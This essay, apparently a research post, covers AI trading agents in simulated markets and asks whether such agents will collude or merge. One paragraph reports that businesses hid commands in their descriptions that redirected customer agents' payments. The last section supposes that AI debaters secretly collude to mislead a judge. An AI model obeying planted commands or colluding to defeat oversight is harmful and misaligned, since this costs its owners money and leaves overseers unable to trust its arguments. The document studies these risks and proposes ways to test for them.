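Most agents improved their offers a penny at a time, and the GPT-5.4 traders usually waited until the gap between the best bid and the best offer had almost closed. At a penny a time, closing a $1 gap takes 100 improvements, and the 22 traders shared 300 turns per round. A longer round might have produced more trades. Still, Gode and Sunder's random bidders did better in somewhat different markets, so it seems that a market can do worse when traders hold out for every penny than when they bid at random.

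The rules of exchange also affect the outcome. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) tested groups of four buyers and four sellers under five sets of rules, with the same values and costs, and attributes the differences in outcome to the rules. In one version, each buyer met one random seller and each named one price, so a profitable trade could fail because they guessed badly.

People miss gains too. In the bargaining game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language-model agents captured 62% of an upper limit on the players' joint gain, compared with 59% for people and 80% for the best statistical agents. Because the players had private information, Myerson and Satterthwaite's result suggests that no honest arrangement could have reached the limit.

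*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft that was closer to everyday shopping. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among up to 300 businesses, which had agents of their own. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. An order was worth twice the average price of its items if it met all of the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise.

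When the market showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that agents accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time, so better offers that arrived later were often useless.

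Bansal and colleagues also let businesses try to exploit the customers' agents with fake awards, false warnings about competitors, or commands hidden in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for these tricks. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and hidden commands often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. When an agent pays for an unsuitable meal, its customer loses the whole price, but another member of the market receives the money, so the group takes a loss only if we count just the customers' agents as the group.

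In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned each person a stronger or weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less than the weaker one. The median price was $12.

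People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger model did. The gains were divided unequally, but this was not a money pump, because both sides of a deal could still benefit. One agent wasted its owner's money by buying him the same snowboard he already had, although no one was exploiting it.

### Moving the money between owners

These three trading experiments didn't test whether the group's choices depended on who held the money. In Struski and colleagues' auction, each trader had a fixed value or cost and was told to make as many dollars as possible, so moving money between traders should not have changed the bids of anyone who followed the instructions. The customers in Microsoft's market also had fixed values for their orders. In Project Deal, everyone started with the same $100.

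Project Deal would be easy to turn into a wealth-transfer test, because the same people and goods appeared in all four runs. Anthropic could give half the agents small budgets and half large ones, then reverse the budgets in the next run. The agents spent about $58 per person in the main run, so the small budget would probably have to be well below that to affect many purchases.

If the group's purchases stayed the same after the switch, similar tastes would be a plausible explanation, especially if one model runs all the agents. Different models may also have similar tastes, since Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities are more alike among larger models. Agents that followed these shared tastes instead of their owners' wishes could look like a single buyer without having made a contract.

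### Will trading agents merge into one?

Soares, Wentworth and Lorell predict that sufficiently capable agents will find the gains they are missing and use contracts to reach a joint goal. AI agents may have some advantages over people here. They can negotiate quickly and with little effort, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that they may deal with copies of themselves or have access to one another's internal parameters. An agent that could read another's parameters might be able to check a promise that a person would have to take on trust. Agents could also start with small agreements, such as insuring each other against a bad week, and extend them later.

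The opposite forecast is that the agents will remain a market. One reason is that an agent can't promise much if its owner can replace it tomorrow. Another is that owners have good reason to keep their limits secret, since a seller who reveals the lowest price they would accept is likely to be paid no more than that. Law could be a third reason. Anthropic says that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf don't exist yet, and lawmakers could forbid competing firms' agents to make contracts with each other. But they could also make contracts between agents enforceable, which would help the agents merge.

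A theoretical model shows how much may depend on enforcement. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents divide their money between their own services and those of others, and care about their long-run average utility. Suppose two agents start with 50 cents each. An agent gets 1 unit of utility from each dollar it spends on its own services and 1.5 units from each dollar it spends on the other's.

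- If neither buys from the other, each gets 0.5 units per period.
- If both spend everything on the other's services, each gets 0.75.
- But money spent at home stays at home, while money spent on the other agent's services leaves. If one agent spends everything on the other, the other does better by keeping some of its money at home and slowly accumulating more.

Full trade therefore breaks down without an agreement, even though it would benefit both agents. In this model, each agent must value the other's services at least twice as much as its own for full trade to last without one. The result assumes that agents never change how they divide their spending, so they can't punish each other for holding back. Agents that could sign a binding contract, or stop buying from a partner who held back, might get the benefits of full trade.

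The forecast that agents will merge would be less credible if highly capable agents could easily make binding agreements and gain a lot from them, but failed to capture those gains in repeated trials. The double auction is only weak evidence against the forecast. GPT-5.4 missed more of the available gains than its smaller version did, but the traders had no way to make side agreements, and Struski and colleagues didn't design the experiment to measure the effect of model size. Stronger evidence would be that the group's purchases kept changing with the distribution of wealth even as the agents became more capable and contracts became easier to make.

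The forecast that agents will remain a market would be in doubt if agents with different owners began to share gains and losses without a court or a common owner making them. Their purchases would then stay the same whichever of them held the money. High prices alone would not show this. In Struski and colleagues' auctions, the average price among GPT-5.4-mini traders was 13 to 33 cents above the competitive level of $2, but the researchers warn against reading such prices as collusion, because agents that aren't colluding may also fail to reach the competitive price. Better evidence would be an agent that repeatedly gave up profitable trades to help another owner's agent and later received something in return.

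Agents might also hide a joint goal. This matters for AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. If the debaters secretly worked together, their arguments could still look adversarial, but the judge could no longer rely on them to expose each other's mistakes. A record of past debates might not reveal the collusion, so testing for it would require interventions, such as changing what one debater gains from winning and checking whether the debaters' arguments change as a one-agent model predicts.
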